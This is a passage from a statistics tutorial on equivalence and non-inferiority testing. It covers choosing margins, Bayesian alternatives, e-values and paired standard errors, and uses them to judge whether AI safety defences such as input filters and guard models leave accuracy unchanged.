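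Both comparisons passed the equivalence test, which supports the claim that the gaps in accuracy are below 2 points. But both intervals exclude zero, so the data don't support the paper's conclusion that the detector "does not favor or penalize any demographic group". The gaps are also large relative to the number of errors, since the detector misclassified 2.3% of western recordings and 1.3% of eastern ones.

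The 200-question example in the table shows neither a difference nor equivalence, so the evaluation was too small. Failing the equivalence test in this way is not evidence that the systems differ, as Müller and colleagues demonstrated. They randomly split 2,560 genuine recordings of harmless sentences into two halves. Random halves do not differ systematically, yet the comparison failed the equivalence test, with an interval of −2.7 to +0.8 points.

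In the last row of the table, the whole interval lies below −2, so the developer has good evidence that the defence lowers accuracy by more than 2 points. When a difference is significant but its interval crosses one of the bounds, the change may or may not be large enough to matter. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports such a case from comparing pairs of measurement settings on 198 science questions, using the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities. With a margin of 0.015, all three comparisons were inconclusive, although the interval for a change in temperature (which controls the randomness of the model's output) excluded zero.

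### When only a loss matters

Most developers would be happy if a defence raised accuracy, so they can run only the loss test, which is called a non-inferiority test. It rules out a loss of m or more and puts no limit on the gain. The filter's result stays the same, because the loss test determined it, with a p-value of 0.016.

Testing only for non-inferiority does change the result for Bhowmik's reranker, which failed the equivalence test with bounds of ±3 points only because the test could not rule out a gain of more than 3 points. The reranker would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points, with a p-value of about 0.014. Non-inferiority is the natural test if the developer wants to know whether the reranker makes the agent worse, since it would be odd to fail a defence because it might help too much.

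There are still good reasons to test both sides. A filter that only blocks or cuts text should rarely improve answers, so a gain of several points suggests that something other than the defence changed, such as the model version or the scoring. This happened in Bhowmik's study with the two defences that never blocked anything. A developer also needs to test both sides to say that accuracy is "unchanged", since a non-inferiority test supports only "not worse by m or more". Testing both sides also makes sense when a difference in either direction would be a problem, as with an accuracy gap between men and women.

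The developer should choose between equivalence and non-inferiority testing before seeing the results. Someone who plans an equivalence test, finds a surprisingly large accuracy gain and then switches to non-inferiority is dropping the one-sided test that failed.

Drug regulators accept a significance level of 5% for each of the two tests in bioequivalence studies, but usually expect 2.5% in non-inferiority trials. Testing at 2.5% is equivalent to checking the lower end of a 95% interval. It also matches the 2.5% chance that an ordinary two-sided difference test at 5% will wrongly find a new treatment better. The filter passes at either level, since its 95% interval extends only to −1.9.

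Müller and colleagues use three clinical trials to argue that their own test was demanding. CAP-IT compared lower and higher doses, and shorter and longer courses, of the antibiotic amoxicillin in children with pneumonia, and measured how many needed further antibiotics. AMPLIFY compared the blood thinner apixaban with standard treatment for blood clots. SECOND-LINE compared two drug combinations for HIV. All three were non-inferiority trials, so only one end of the interval mattered. The last column of the table gives the risk of wrongly passing a treatment whose true difference equals the margin.

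| Study | Margin (points) | Confidence interval | Risk of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP-IT | 8 | 90% | 5% |
| AMPLIFY | 3.5 | 95% | 2.5% |
| SECOND-LINE | 12 | 95% | 2.5% |
| DETECT-3B-Omni | 2 | 99% | 0.5% |

The comparison of confidence levels is fair, and 99% is a high standard. The filter would fail it, because its 99% interval extends to −2.2 points. The comparison of margins is much weaker, because CAP-IT's 8 points refer to children who need more antibiotics and SECOND-LINE's 12 points to patients whose HIV the drugs suppress. Neither margin is a guide to how large an accuracy gap matters in a speech detector. The detector was wrong on only 1.7% of recordings overall, so a rise of almost 2 points in its error rate would more than double its errors and could still lie inside the bounds.

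### Is a confidence interval enough?

A 90% confidence interval and a margin determine the result of TOST, so the test itself is arguably unnecessary. Wellek and Blettner, in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, call confidence intervals the simplest way to demonstrate equivalence, although they recommend tests optimised for power when researchers want to keep the number of patients low. An interval is also more useful to readers who disagree with the developer about the margin. A hospital that can tolerate a loss of only 1 point can see from "−1.72 to +0.12" that the evidence is insufficient for its purposes, but it cannot tell this from "equivalent, p = 0.016".

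This is a good argument for always reporting the interval, but a margin is still needed, because without one the developer can describe almost any interval as showing a "small" change. A developer who sees the interval of −1.72 to +0.12 and then chooses a margin of 2 will always pass. The 5% risk no longer applies, because the margin depends on the data being tested.

The useful part of TOST is committing to a margin, and the p-value adds little to the confidence interval. It shows how narrowly a defence passed, but readers can see that from the distance between the interval and the bound.

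### Bayesian alternatives

Some statisticians think significance tests are the wrong tool and prefer Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of Δ was beforehand. One such method is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to their probability under another. The first hypothesis is usually that the effect is exactly zero, and the second that there is some effect. By convention, a value above 3 is then moderate evidence for no effect, and a value below 1/3 is moderate evidence for an effect.

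Unlike a difference test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for no effect, and researchers sometimes use it interchangeably with TOST. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audits a benchmark that tests whether models abandon correct answers when users object. It supports each null result with either TOST or a Bayes factor, never with a p-value above 0.05 alone. This is better than common practice, but TOST and a Bayes factor can disagree.

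In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), 20 language models rated the risk of 49 harmful prompts from 0 to 1, with and without a string of adversarial text at the end. The Bayes factor favoured no effect of the added text for 16 models, favoured an effect for two and was inconclusive for two. The two one-sided tests (TOST) showed that ratings with and without the text were equivalent within ±0.15 for 16 models and within ±0.20 for 19.

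One of the two models with a detectable effect was GPT-4.1, whose average rating fell by 0.039 when the text was added. Its Bayes factor was 0.19, so the data were about five times as probable if there was an effect than if there was none. TOST still established equivalence within ±0.15, making this another case of "different, yet equivalent". Leong explains that GPT-4.1's ratings varied very little, which made even a small shift easy to detect. The other model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a larger shift of +0.127 and passed at ±0.20 but not at ±0.15, so the conclusion for that model depends on the margin.

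The usual Bayes factor compares an effect of exactly zero with a non-zero effect. Developers of a safety defence seldom need this comparison, because few would expect a filter to have exactly zero effect and they mainly want to know whether the effect is small. The result also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the prior for the size of any effect is a normal distribution centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the Bayes factor for the filter data is 0.9, which favours neither hypothesis. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the same data give a Bayes factor of 6.4 in favour of no effect, because an observed loss of 0.8 points is unlikely when large effects are expected. A Bayes factor can instead compare an effect inside the bounds with one outside them, which is the comparison developers need, but it still requires a prior.

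A simpler Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the true Δ lies inside the bounds. If every value of Δ was equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), the probability is 98.4% that Δ is within ±2 points and 64% that it is within ±1. The first figure is almost exactly 1 minus the TOST p-value, so requiring 95% would normally lead to the same decision as TOST. The 64% is more informative than "equivalence not shown", and many readers already misread p-values as probabilities of this kind. A prior that strongly favours small changes would raise both percentages, so a developer who publishes such a result should include the flat-prior version to show readers how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

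Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, made a more fundamental objection in reply to Berger and Hsu. He argued that approving a generic drug is a decision, and that a good decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Using TOST corresponds to treating all differences outside the bound as equally serious and all differences inside it as harmless. For the filter, a loss of 2.01 points would count the same as a loss of 20, and a loss of 1.99 the same as no loss.

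Lindley replaced this jump with a smooth curve, so that declaring equivalence becomes a gradually worse mistake as the difference grows. He treated approving a very different drug as 19 times as serious as rejecting an identical one. In his example, where the standard error is a fifth of the margin, TOST accepts observed differences of up to about two-thirds of the margin, while the smooth curve accepts up to 98% of it. In the filter test, where the margin is 2 points, TOST accepts an observed change of up to 1.1 points and Lindley's curve up to about 1.9. Lindley suspected that his curve gave uncertainty too little weight, and he preferred something between the two.

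His argument is strong when a developer is deciding whether to deploy a defence, because the developer has to weigh the attacks it prevents against the correct answers it loses, and a pass or fail at 2 points is a crude way to do that. It is less convincing for a published claim that accuracy is unchanged, because the developer may disagree about which mistakes are serious with users, who are harmed most by wrong answers. With TOST, users need to examine only the margin and the error rate, which are both easy to state in advance.

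## Choosing the equivalence bounds

The input filter in the running example passed with bounds of ±2 points and failed with bounds of ±1, on the same 2,000 questions, so readers can't interpret "equivalent" without knowing the bounds. With bounds of ±50 points, even the AgentDojo detector would pass, despite the 27.5-point drop it caused.

The equivalence bounds express a judgement about how much loss of accuracy is tolerable, so no calculation from the test data can show which bounds are right. Developers have a motive to set wide bounds, because these make the test easier to pass with less data. In practice, they derive the bounds from a deployment decision, a previously measured effect, the noise in the evaluation, or convention.

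### The loss that would change a decision

The most defensible margin is the smallest loss that would make the developer decide against the defence. Percentage points are easier to judge when converted into wrong answers. For a product that handles a million ordinary questions a day, a loss of 2 points means 20,000 more wrong answers a day, or about 7 million a year. The filter's 90% interval of −1.72 to +0.12 points ranges from 17,200 more wrong answers a day to 1,200 fewer.

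Whether 20,000 is too many depends on what the defence prevents. If the developer can say how many ordinary wrong answers are as bad as one harmful answer, the break-even loss is

m = (harmful answers prevented per day × wrong answers as bad as one harmful answer) / ordinary questions per day

A defence that prevents 100 harmful answers a day, each as bad as 200 wrong ones, breaks even if it causes 20,000 extra wrong answers a day, a drop in accuracy of 2 percentage points.

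The exchange rate is the weak part, because nobody can measure it and reasonable people could differ on it by a factor of ten. Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. A wrong drug dose can do far more damage than a wrong release date for a film, so a developer may need a stricter margin for some kinds of question. And the people who set the rate are seldom the ones who get the wrong answers. Still, a critic who sees the numbers behind a margin can say which one is wrong, which is impossible with a bare "±2 points".

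### A fraction of a known effect

Drug regulators face this problem in trials that compare a new drug with an established one and have no placebo group. If the margin is too wide, a drug that does nothing can pass. Guidelines from 1998 and 2000 by the ICH, an international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, base the choice of margin on "both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement", as quoted by Koobs and Koning (2026) in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*. A 2025 draft from the European Medicines Agency still asks for a margin fixed in advance.

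FDA guidance from 2016 describes two steps for choosing the margin. Statisticians first estimate how much better than a placebo the established drug reliably is, usually from the lower end of a confidence interval from earlier trials. Doctors then decide how much of that benefit would be acceptable to lose, often half. If earlier trials showed that a drug prevents between 4 and 8 deaths per 100 patients, the reliable benefit is 4 and the margin might be 2.

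A safety defence has no placebo comparison on which to base the margin, but a developer can use the accuracy gain from the last model upgrade instead. If the upgrade reliably raised accuracy by 4 points, a margin of 2 points requires the defended model to keep at least half of that gain. However, the size of an upgrade does not necessarily indicate how much accuracy loss is harmful. After a 20-point upgrade, the same rule would allow a 10-point loss.

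Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, applied the drug-trial rule to the training of image generators. In their training method, a generator scores most of its own pictures, and outside models score only one in 16 or one in 32. They wanted to show that the results were no worse than when a judge model scored every picture. Their margin was half the difference between full judging and self-scoring alone, or twice the standard error of the original generator's score if that was larger. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, full judging reached 56.0% and self-scoring alone 44.9%, so half the 11.1-point difference was 5.55 points.

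This margin of 5.55 points is generous because it is half of the 11.1-point gap between full judging and self-scoring, and self-scoring made the generator worse. The generator scored 49.5% before any of this training, and self-scoring lowered that by 4.6 points. Measured from the original generator, the benefit of full judging is 6.5 points, and half of that is 3.25. One simpler variant, which used outside scores for one picture in 16, had an interval reaching down to −3.96 points, so it passes with a margin of 5.55 but fails with 3.25.

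The full method at one picture in 32 passes either way, because the lower end of its interval is only −1.00. Chen and Pan's sensitivity analysis shows that it would pass even at the minimum margin of 2.70.

They also measured the known effect in the same experiment as the comparison, whereas regulators take it from earlier trials. If the self-scoring runs had come out 2 points low by chance, the margin would have been 1 point too wide.

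With any of these methods, small permitted losses can add up. If a developer adds five defences in turn and tests each new version against the previous one with a margin of 2 points, accuracy could fall by almost 10 points without any test failing. Drug statisticians call this "biocreep". The remedy is to compare every version with the same undefended system.

### Run-to-run noise

Some researchers set the margin at the level of random variation between runs. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to make an image classifier forget one class of pictures. It compares a popular method, which changes only the weights that seem most relevant to that class, with changing a random half of the weights and with changing all of them. For each, it measures how often a simple attack can still recognise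 the forgotten class from the model's internal features.

The equivalence bounds were set in advance at ±5 points because the results varied by about 3 to 4 points between random seeds. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time with the targeted weights, 93.9% with random weights and 93.6% with all weights. Every pair passed the equivalence test with p below 0.001.

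Habbati and colleagues chose bounds of ±5 points on the grounds that a smaller difference could not be told apart from noise and would not matter to an attacker. The first reason does not hold for the numbers they compared. Averaged over ten classes, recovery varied by less than 1 point between seeds, so the experiment could detect differences much smaller than 5 points. The second reason is the one that matters, but they give no argument for it.

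The general objection to basing the bounds on noise is that noise determines how small a change an evaluation can detect, which has nothing to do with how large a loss users can tolerate. Unlike a real loss, which recurs every day, random variation also cancels out over many questions. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of its answers switched but its accuracy moved by only 0.02 points.

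Basing the margin on noise also makes it easier for a defence to pass when accuracy is measured poorly. On CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, recovery was much noisier, and all three comparisons were inconclusive at ±5 points. The published differences and p-values imply that all three would have passed with bounds of about ±9. Habbati and colleagues kept ±5 and switched to a less noisy measure, on which the differences were at most 0.6 points and every comparison passed. When an evaluation is too noisy for the margin that users need, the developer should likewise improve the evaluation rather than widen the margin.

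### Round numbers and tight budgets

Many margins are simply round numbers. Published bounds include ±2 points in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ±5 in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* and ±10 in the *NOLLI* study of logic puzzles. A shared convention prevents people from choosing a convenient margin. Every maker of a generic drug, for example, faces the same limits. Developers of AI defences have no such standard, so they can still choose whichever round number suits them.

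Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, altered the internal activations of language models (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) to make harmful tool calls more frequent or, as a safety defence, less frequent. When they chose the strength of the alteration, they set a round-number limit, allowing accuracy on legitimate tool tasks to fall by at most 5 points.

Bonás and colleagues checked this on 86 tasks, where a net loss of four tasks (4.7 points) passes. But if one task in 20 changes its result, a 90% interval on 86 tasks extends about 4 points either side of the estimate, so a setting that passed could lower accuracy by more than 8 points. They say that passing these checks does not establish non-inferiority on the final tasks.

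The final test had 914 tasks, enough to show how much the conclusion depends on the margin. In Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the defence turned 35 right results wrong and 12 wrong results right, so Δ was −2.5 points, with a standard error of 0.75 points and a 90% interval from about −3.7 to −1.3. There is strong evidence that this version lowers accuracy, but it would still pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points, though not one with a margin of 3.

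A limited budget also encourages wide margins, since halving the margin takes about four times as many questions. A developer who can run only a few hundred questions may settle on ±5 because the defence could not pass with a tighter margin. The margin then depends on the budget instead of on how much harm users should accept. It would be better to keep the right margin and report that the evaluation was too small to reach a conclusion.

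### Percentage points or relative errors

A fixed number of points means different things at different levels of accuracy. A loss of 2 points takes a system from 98% to 96% and doubles its errors. A loss of 2 points from 70% adds only a fifteenth to the errors, which rise from 30% to 32%. A relative margin limits the growth in errors instead:

m = allowed increase in errors × error rate without the defence

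| Accuracy without the defence | Errors per 1,000 questions | Errors after a 2-point loss | Increase in errors | Margin that allows 10% more errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 40 | 100% | 0.2 points |
| 90% | 100 | 120 | 20% | 1 point |
| 80% | 200 | 220 | 10% | 2 points |
| 70% | 300 | 320 | 7% | 3 points |

For systems that people rely on without checking, a relative margin is a better guide than one in percentage points. People check the work of a system that is wrong 30% of the time but tend to trust one that is wrong 2% of the time, so an extra error from the more accurate system is more likely to go unnoticed. The argument for percentage points is that the harm to users depends on the number of wrong answers, and a million questions produce 20,000 extra errors in every row of the table.

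Relative margins become impractical when accuracy is near 100%. A margin of 0.2 points requires a very large test set, and on many benchmarks some of the last 2% of "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. The error rate in the formula is also an estimate, so if the developer takes it from the same run as the comparison, the margin changes with the data. A simple solution is to take the rate from an earlier run, convert the relative margin into points, and fix that number.

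It must also be clear what a percentage bound is relative to. At 98% accuracy, "a 2% relative loss" usually means a fall to about 96%, which is 2% fewer right answers but 98% more wrong ones.

### Unequal bounds and larger safety gains

The two bounds can be different distances from zero. With bounds of −1 and +3 points, the loss test uses −1, the gain test uses +3, and the 90% interval has to fit between them. The FDA's limits for generics, 20% below and 25% above the reference drug, are symmetric as ratios because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8, so the rule gives the same answer whichever drug is the reference.

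The loss bound protects users, while the gain bound mainly catches errors in the comparison, such as a changed model version. The developer should therefore set the gain bound at the largest gain that the defence could plausibly cause. This may be less than 1 point for a filter that only blocks text, but it could be many points for a reminder added to the prompt, as AgentDojo showed.

The break-even formula implies that a defence that prevents more harm should get a wider loss bound. In the Llama-3.1-8B example from *PRISM*, the share of responses with a harmful tool call fell from 69.5% to 42.8%, and many developers would accept a 2.5-point loss on legitimate tasks for that reduction. Rejecting the defence because it failed an equivalence test at ±2 points would ignore how much harm it prevents.

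A user who reads that a defence "leaves accuracy unchanged" takes this as a statement about accuracy. If the margin grows with the safety benefit, a very effective defence could lose 6 points and still be described the same way as a weak one that lost 1. A developer deciding whether to deploy can use the break-even loss as the margin, however large, but a public claim of unchanged accuracy needs a margin that would satisfy users who get no benefit from the defence. If a defence passes only the wider margin, the report should say that it lowers accuracy and that the developer considers the loss worthwhile.

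Basing the margin on the safety benefit also makes it depend on how accurately that benefit is measured, and the measurement error can be large. For Llama-3.1-70B, Bonás and colleagues had several AI judges decide which tool calls were harmful. The measured reduction in harmful calls ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on the judge. A rule that allowed a loss of 1 point of accuracy for every 10 points of safety gained would give a margin between 1.2 and 3.9 points for the same responses.

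### Fixing the bounds before the results

A developer who picks the bounds after seeing the interval can always pass, so the 5% error rate of TOST no longer protects users.

In *PRISM*, Bonás and colleagues are unusually candid that one set of equivalence bounds came after the results. They compared two versions of their defence, one trained on the model's own harmful responses and the other on the responses of a compressed copy of the model. Difference tests found no significant gap, which, as the paper correctly notes, does not establish equivalence. A reviewer then suggested an equivalence test with bounds of ±7 points. All five comparisons passed, even with 98% intervals to allow for the five tests.

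The paper labels this analysis exploratory and adds that nobody had independently shown 7 points to be negligible. This caution is justified, because in Ministral-3-8B both ways of building the alteration changed the rate of harmful calls by only about 6 points in either direction. With bounds of ±7 points, an alteration that did nothing could count as equivalent to either of them. Setting the margin at half the known effect would have given bounds of about ±3 points.

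The result also depends on setting the bounds at ±7. For one comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, an interval elsewhere in the paper, computed at a higher confidence level, runs from −7.01 to +3.15. Rescaled to 98%, the interval would extend down to about −5.9, so that comparison would have failed the equivalence test with bounds of ±5.

Before the test, the developer should write down the bounds and the reasons for them, together with the question set, the scoring rule, the significance level and the exact versions of both systems. Changing any of these after seeing the results can turn a fail into a pass. A dated public registration lets outsiders check that the plan predates the results.

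Zhang and Yang (2026) used a stricter method in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which studies what happens when a research pipeline switches to a newer version of the language model that grades its work. Before each of six stages, they stored a cryptographic fingerprint of the settings, prompts and analysis code, so that any later change would be detectable. They also logged 17 amendments to the plan, which lets readers judge whether each change was justified.

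Readers also need to know which claims the plan covers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) lists every claim in its abstract with a status. "Confirmatory" claims follow a preregistration, "registered" claims come from an analysis that was written before the runs but is still exploratory, and "exploratory" claims come from decisions made after seeing data or without registration. The paper's claim about how typing errors affect AI classifiers, which uses a 2-point margin on paired accuracy, is "registered". A developer could easily add a status column to a table of equivalence results.

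If the developer has already seen the results, they can treat them as a pilot, set the bounds and test again on new questions. Zhang and Yang did something similar with their rules for accepting a new grading model. They set the thresholds by convention after seeing some of the data, then froze them and applied them to two new pairs of models. For one pair, the old and new graders disagreed on 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions, just above the 10% threshold for recalibrating. A larger sample gave 33%, which confirmed that recalibration was needed.

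### Reporting the tightest bound instead

Because margins are hard to justify, some researchers report the smallest margin at which their data would pass the test instead of choosing one in advance. For symmetric bounds, this is the distance from zero to the further end of the 90% confidence interval, which is 1.72 points for the filter.

If many developers computed bounds in this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be larger than the true change. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the filter changes accuracy by less than 1.72 points. The data do not show that a change of 1.72 points is too small to matter.

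Zhang and Yang gave the old and new graders identical background facts to see whether this would reduce the gap between their scores. It had little effect, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more. For the content of the facts alone, separate from their format, the bound was 0.174 standard deviations. Zhang and Yang call these figures "exclusion bounds" rather than declarations of equivalence because they derived the margins from the data.

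An exclusion bound still needs something to compare it with. In two of the model families, the gap between old and new graders was about 0.3 standard deviations, so a bound of 0.143 does not rule out that the facts closed almost half the gap. In another test, Zhang and Yang found a non-significant correlation of 0.156 from 40 objects, with an exclusion bound of 0.412. Readers can see from the large bound that the null result is weak.

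The choice of margin hardly matters when the bound is tight enough. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computations of language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. He scored their answers by AUROC, the probability that an altered run gets a higher "something changed" score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. Instead of choosing a margin, he explained, he reported the tightest one the data supported, which was 0.15 percentage points. Nobody could build a useful detector on an advantage that small, so any sensible margin would lead to the same conclusion. The choice does matter for the filter's 1.72 points, because some users would accept that loss and others would not.

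#### Choosing the confidence level afterwards

The 95% guarantee holds only if the developer fixed the confidence level in advance. If the developer sees that the 95% bound is 1.72 points and the 80% bound for a loss is 1.27 points, then reports whichever sounds better, neither bound keeps its guarantee.

Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, it averages at most 1 over repeated studies. A value of 20 or more can therefore occur at most one time in 20. For the filter, a simple e-value against "the loss is m or more" is the likelihood of the observed Δ if the true change is zero, divided by its likelihood if the true loss is exactly m:

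e(m) = exp( m × (m + 2Δ) / (2 × SE²) )

The bound at 95% confidence is the smallest m, counting upwards from the observed loss, for which e(m) reaches 20. At 99% it has to reach 100. The developer can look at the whole curve of bounds and then pick one. Calculated this way, the bounds on the filter's loss are wider:

| Confidence | Bound on the loss, level fixed in advance | Bound on the loss, level chosen afterwards |
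|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.27 points | 2.08 points |
| 90% | 1.51 points | 2.24 points |
| 95% | 1.72 points | 2.38 points |
| 99% | 2.09 points | 2.67 points |

The freedom to choose later makes it harder to rule out a given loss here. The filter passed the ordinary test with a margin of 2 points, but its e-value against a 2-point loss is only 3.6. The guarantee also holds only on average. Divide the true chance that the selected bound is too small by the chance the developer stated. This ratio averages at most 1, however the developer selects the level, but it can exceed 1 for a particular choice.

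E-values make it easy to combine the results of many small evaluations, because the product of e-values from independent studies is also an e-value. Three independent evaluations with the filter's e-value of 3.6 would give a product of about 47, which is enough to rule out a 2-point loss at the 5% level. E-values from several analyses of the same data can be combined with a weighted average, but not by multiplying them.

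#### Whether a reported bound can replace a fixed margin

Koobs and Koning argue that researchers should stop testing against fixed margins. They discuss two earlier objections. Campbell and Gustafson pointed out in 2021 that data always pass at a margin computed from those same data, so passing proves nothing. Ng noted in 2003 that an identical repeat of the study would pass at that margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a method should instead be judged by how much it helps people make decisions.

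A reported bound helps with decisions. If harm never decreases as the loss of accuracy grows, readers can work out the harm at the bound and be 95% confident that the true harm is no greater, whatever they decide to do. For the filter on a million questions a day, the bound means fewer than 17,200 additional wrong answers a day. Readers told only that the filter passed at ±2 could put the limit no lower than 20,000, and if told only that it failed, they could not set a limit.

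Like Lindley, they object that a fixed margin suits only harm that jumps at that exact value, and add that people would not find margins so hard to choose if such jumps were common. This objection goes too far for a developer who must decide whether to deploy a defence. Even if harm grows smoothly, deploying stops being worthwhile at some loss, and a cautious developer needs to know whether the upper bound on the loss is below that value, which means testing against a fixed margin. The objection is much stronger for published results, because their readers have different break-even points.

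Ng's objection is still a useful warning about replication. If a developer reports a bound of 1.72 points and then uses it as the margin for the next test of the same filter, with the same number of questions, they should expect that test to fail about half the time.

### A worked choice for a guard model

Suppose a company runs a general assistant that answers a million ordinary questions a day with 90% accuracy. It plans to add a guard model that blocks dangerous requests, and it wants to claim that accuracy on ordinary questions is unchanged. A blocked question counts as a wrong answer.

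The company starts with the deployment decision. Earlier tests suggest that the guard would prevent about 50 seriously harmful answers a day. Staff and a panel of customers discuss how many ordinary wrong answers would be as bad as one seriously harmful answer. Their estimates range from 100 to 400, and they settle on 200. The break-even loss is therefore 50 × 200 = 10,000 wrong answers a day, or 1 percentage point of accuracy. Estimates of 100 and 400 would give margins of 0.5 and 2 points.

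Next, the company checks whether a 1-point margin would also be reasonable to users who gain nothing from the guard. At 90% accuracy, a 1-point loss means 10% more errors, which the customers on the panel accept, though they would not accept the 20% increase from a 2-point loss. The last model upgrade raised accuracy by at least 3 points, so users would keep most of that improvement after a 1-point loss. Repeated runs of the unchanged assistant differ by about 0.1 points, so noise between runs probably won't obscure a 1-point loss, but the company doesn't use this figure to set the margin.

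The company therefore sets the main bounds at ±1 point. The upper bound serves only as a check on the comparison, because the guard can only block answers. The company also commits to reporting the result, whatever the outcome, at ±0.5 and ±2 points, the limits of its panel's opinions. It registers the bounds, the reasons for them and the rest of the plan before running the test.

On 20,000 questions, adding the defence changes 350 answers from right to wrong and 250 from wrong to right. The 250 gains come from answers that the model generated afresh. The change in accuracy, Δ, is −0.5 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.70 to −0.30. The defence passes the equivalence test with bounds of ±1 or ±2 points, but fails with bounds of ±0.5 because the interval extends below −0.5.

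The company can write: "The guard lowered accuracy by 0.5 points (90% interval 0.3 to 0.7), which is within the ±1 point margin we set in advance as too small to matter. It did not meet a stricter limit of ±0.5 points." For customers who consider one harmful answer only as bad as 100 wrong ones, the guard's benefit and harm are equal at a loss of 0.5 points. These customers can see from the statement that the test does not settle whether the guard would help them overall.

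## Computing the error of an accuracy comparison

Once the developer has fixed the bounds, the result of an equivalence test depends on the observed Δ and its standard error. Δ is simple to calculate, but the standard error depends on how the developer analyses the data, and the wrong method can reverse the result.

### Paired and unpaired errors

The filter in the running example passed at ±2 points with a standard error of 0.56 points, which came from its 70 losses and 54 gains. Suppose the developer had kept only the totals, 1,600 and 1,584 right answers out of 2,000, and treated them as results on two separate sets of questions. The usual formula adds the variances of the two accuracies:

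standard error = √((0.800 × 0.200 + 0.792 × 0.208) / 2,000) = 0.0127, or 1.27 points

With the same answers as before, the 90% interval widens to −2.9 to +1.3 points, the p-value of the loss test rises from 0.016 to 0.17, and the filter no longer passes at ±2 points.

The difference arises because a question that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other. In the example, the correlation between the two systems' results is 0.81. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, both accuracies fall and Δ barely changes. The unpaired formula omits this correlation and adds the sampling variances of both accuracies in full. As a result, an unpaired analysis of the 2,000 questions is about as informative as a paired analysis of 380.

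The unpaired formula is correct when the two systems answered different questions. When two versions of one system answer the same questions, it almost always overstates the error. This makes an equivalence test harder to pass, so the mistake is a cautious one there. In a difference test, it makes it easier to report "no significant loss".

The totals in the example are compatible with any discordance rate from 0.8% to 40.8%, so the paired standard error could be anywhere from 0.20 to 1.43 points. Developers should therefore publish all four cells of the paired table.

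### Where the simple paired formula fails

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) studied a way to speed up language models in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger model checks it. The concern was that an unsafe draft model might make the larger model's answers less safe. Of 27 equivalence tests with bounds of ±3 points, 25 passed. The two that failed were on MMLU (285 general-knowledge questions) and ARC-Challenge (200 science questions). In both, the two systems answered every question correctly, so the observed difference was zero.

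Kadadekar explains that the estimated standard error was zero as well. At 100% accuracy, the variance formula multiplies 1 by 0, and the paired formula also gives zero because the discordance rate is zero. A zero-width interval at zero would fit inside any bounds, so the failures probably arose because the test statistic divides 3 by 0, which software can't evaluate.

Kadadekar set the two failures aside as artefacts. They aren't evidence of a difference, but a standard error of zero is also wrong, because 200 questions without a disagreement don't guarantee agreement on the next one. The perfect scores were also a reason to check the grading, because models of this size (3 billion parameters or fewer) normally get about a third of MMLU questions wrong.

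With a single discordant question, the simple formula no longer divides by zero, but it is still inaccurate. Suppose a filter loses one right answer in 200 and gains none. The formula gives a 90% interval of −1.32 to +0.32 points and a p-value of 0.001 against a loss of 2 points. If the filter can only lose answers, a true loss of 2 points would produce at most one lost answer in 200 questions 8.9% of the time, so the formula's p-value is nearly 70 times too small.

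The formula goes wrong because it estimates the noise from the discordant questions in the sample. A lucky sample with very few losses makes both Δ and the standard error look small, so the two errors reinforce each other. This happens most easily when accuracy is near 100%, because the discordance rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. Two systems that are each 99% accurate will disagree on at most 4 questions in 200.

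### The score method

Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, avoided a standard error of zero by calculating it as if the null hypothesis were true. If the null hypothesis is that the defence lowers accuracy by 2 points, at least 2% of questions in the population must be discordant, so the standard error is above zero even when the sample contains no discordant questions.

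The loss test takes four steps. L is the number of losses, G the number of gains, n the number of questions and m the margin as a fraction.

1. Assume that the true loss is exactly m, and find the loss rate that best fits the data under that assumption. With A = 2n, B = −(L + G) − (2n + L − G) × m and C = L × m × (1 + m), it is (−B + √(B² − 4AC)) / 2A.
2. Subtract m from the loss rate to get the gain rate.
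3. Calculate the standard error as √((loss rate + gain rate − m²) / n).
4. Divide Δ + m by this standard error. The test passes at the 5% level if the result is above 1.645.

For the gain test, swap L and G and use m − Δ in the last step.

In the running example, 3.5% of questions were losses and 2.7% were gains. If the true drop in accuracy is 2 points, the best-fitting rates are 4.27% for losses and 2.27% for gains. These rates give a standard error of 0.570 points, a test statistic of 2.10 and a p-value of 0.018, while the simple formula gives a p-value of 0.016. When the margin m is zero, the square of the test statistic is McNemar's statistic.

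A 90% score interval contains every value of Δ that neither one-sided test would reject. Software finds its ends by trial and error, but if there are no discordant questions, the interval is simply ±2.71 / (n + 2.71), where 2.71 is the square of 1.645. This gives ±0.9 points for Kadadekar's 285 questions and ±1.3 points for the 200, so both comparisons would have passed with a margin of ±3 points.

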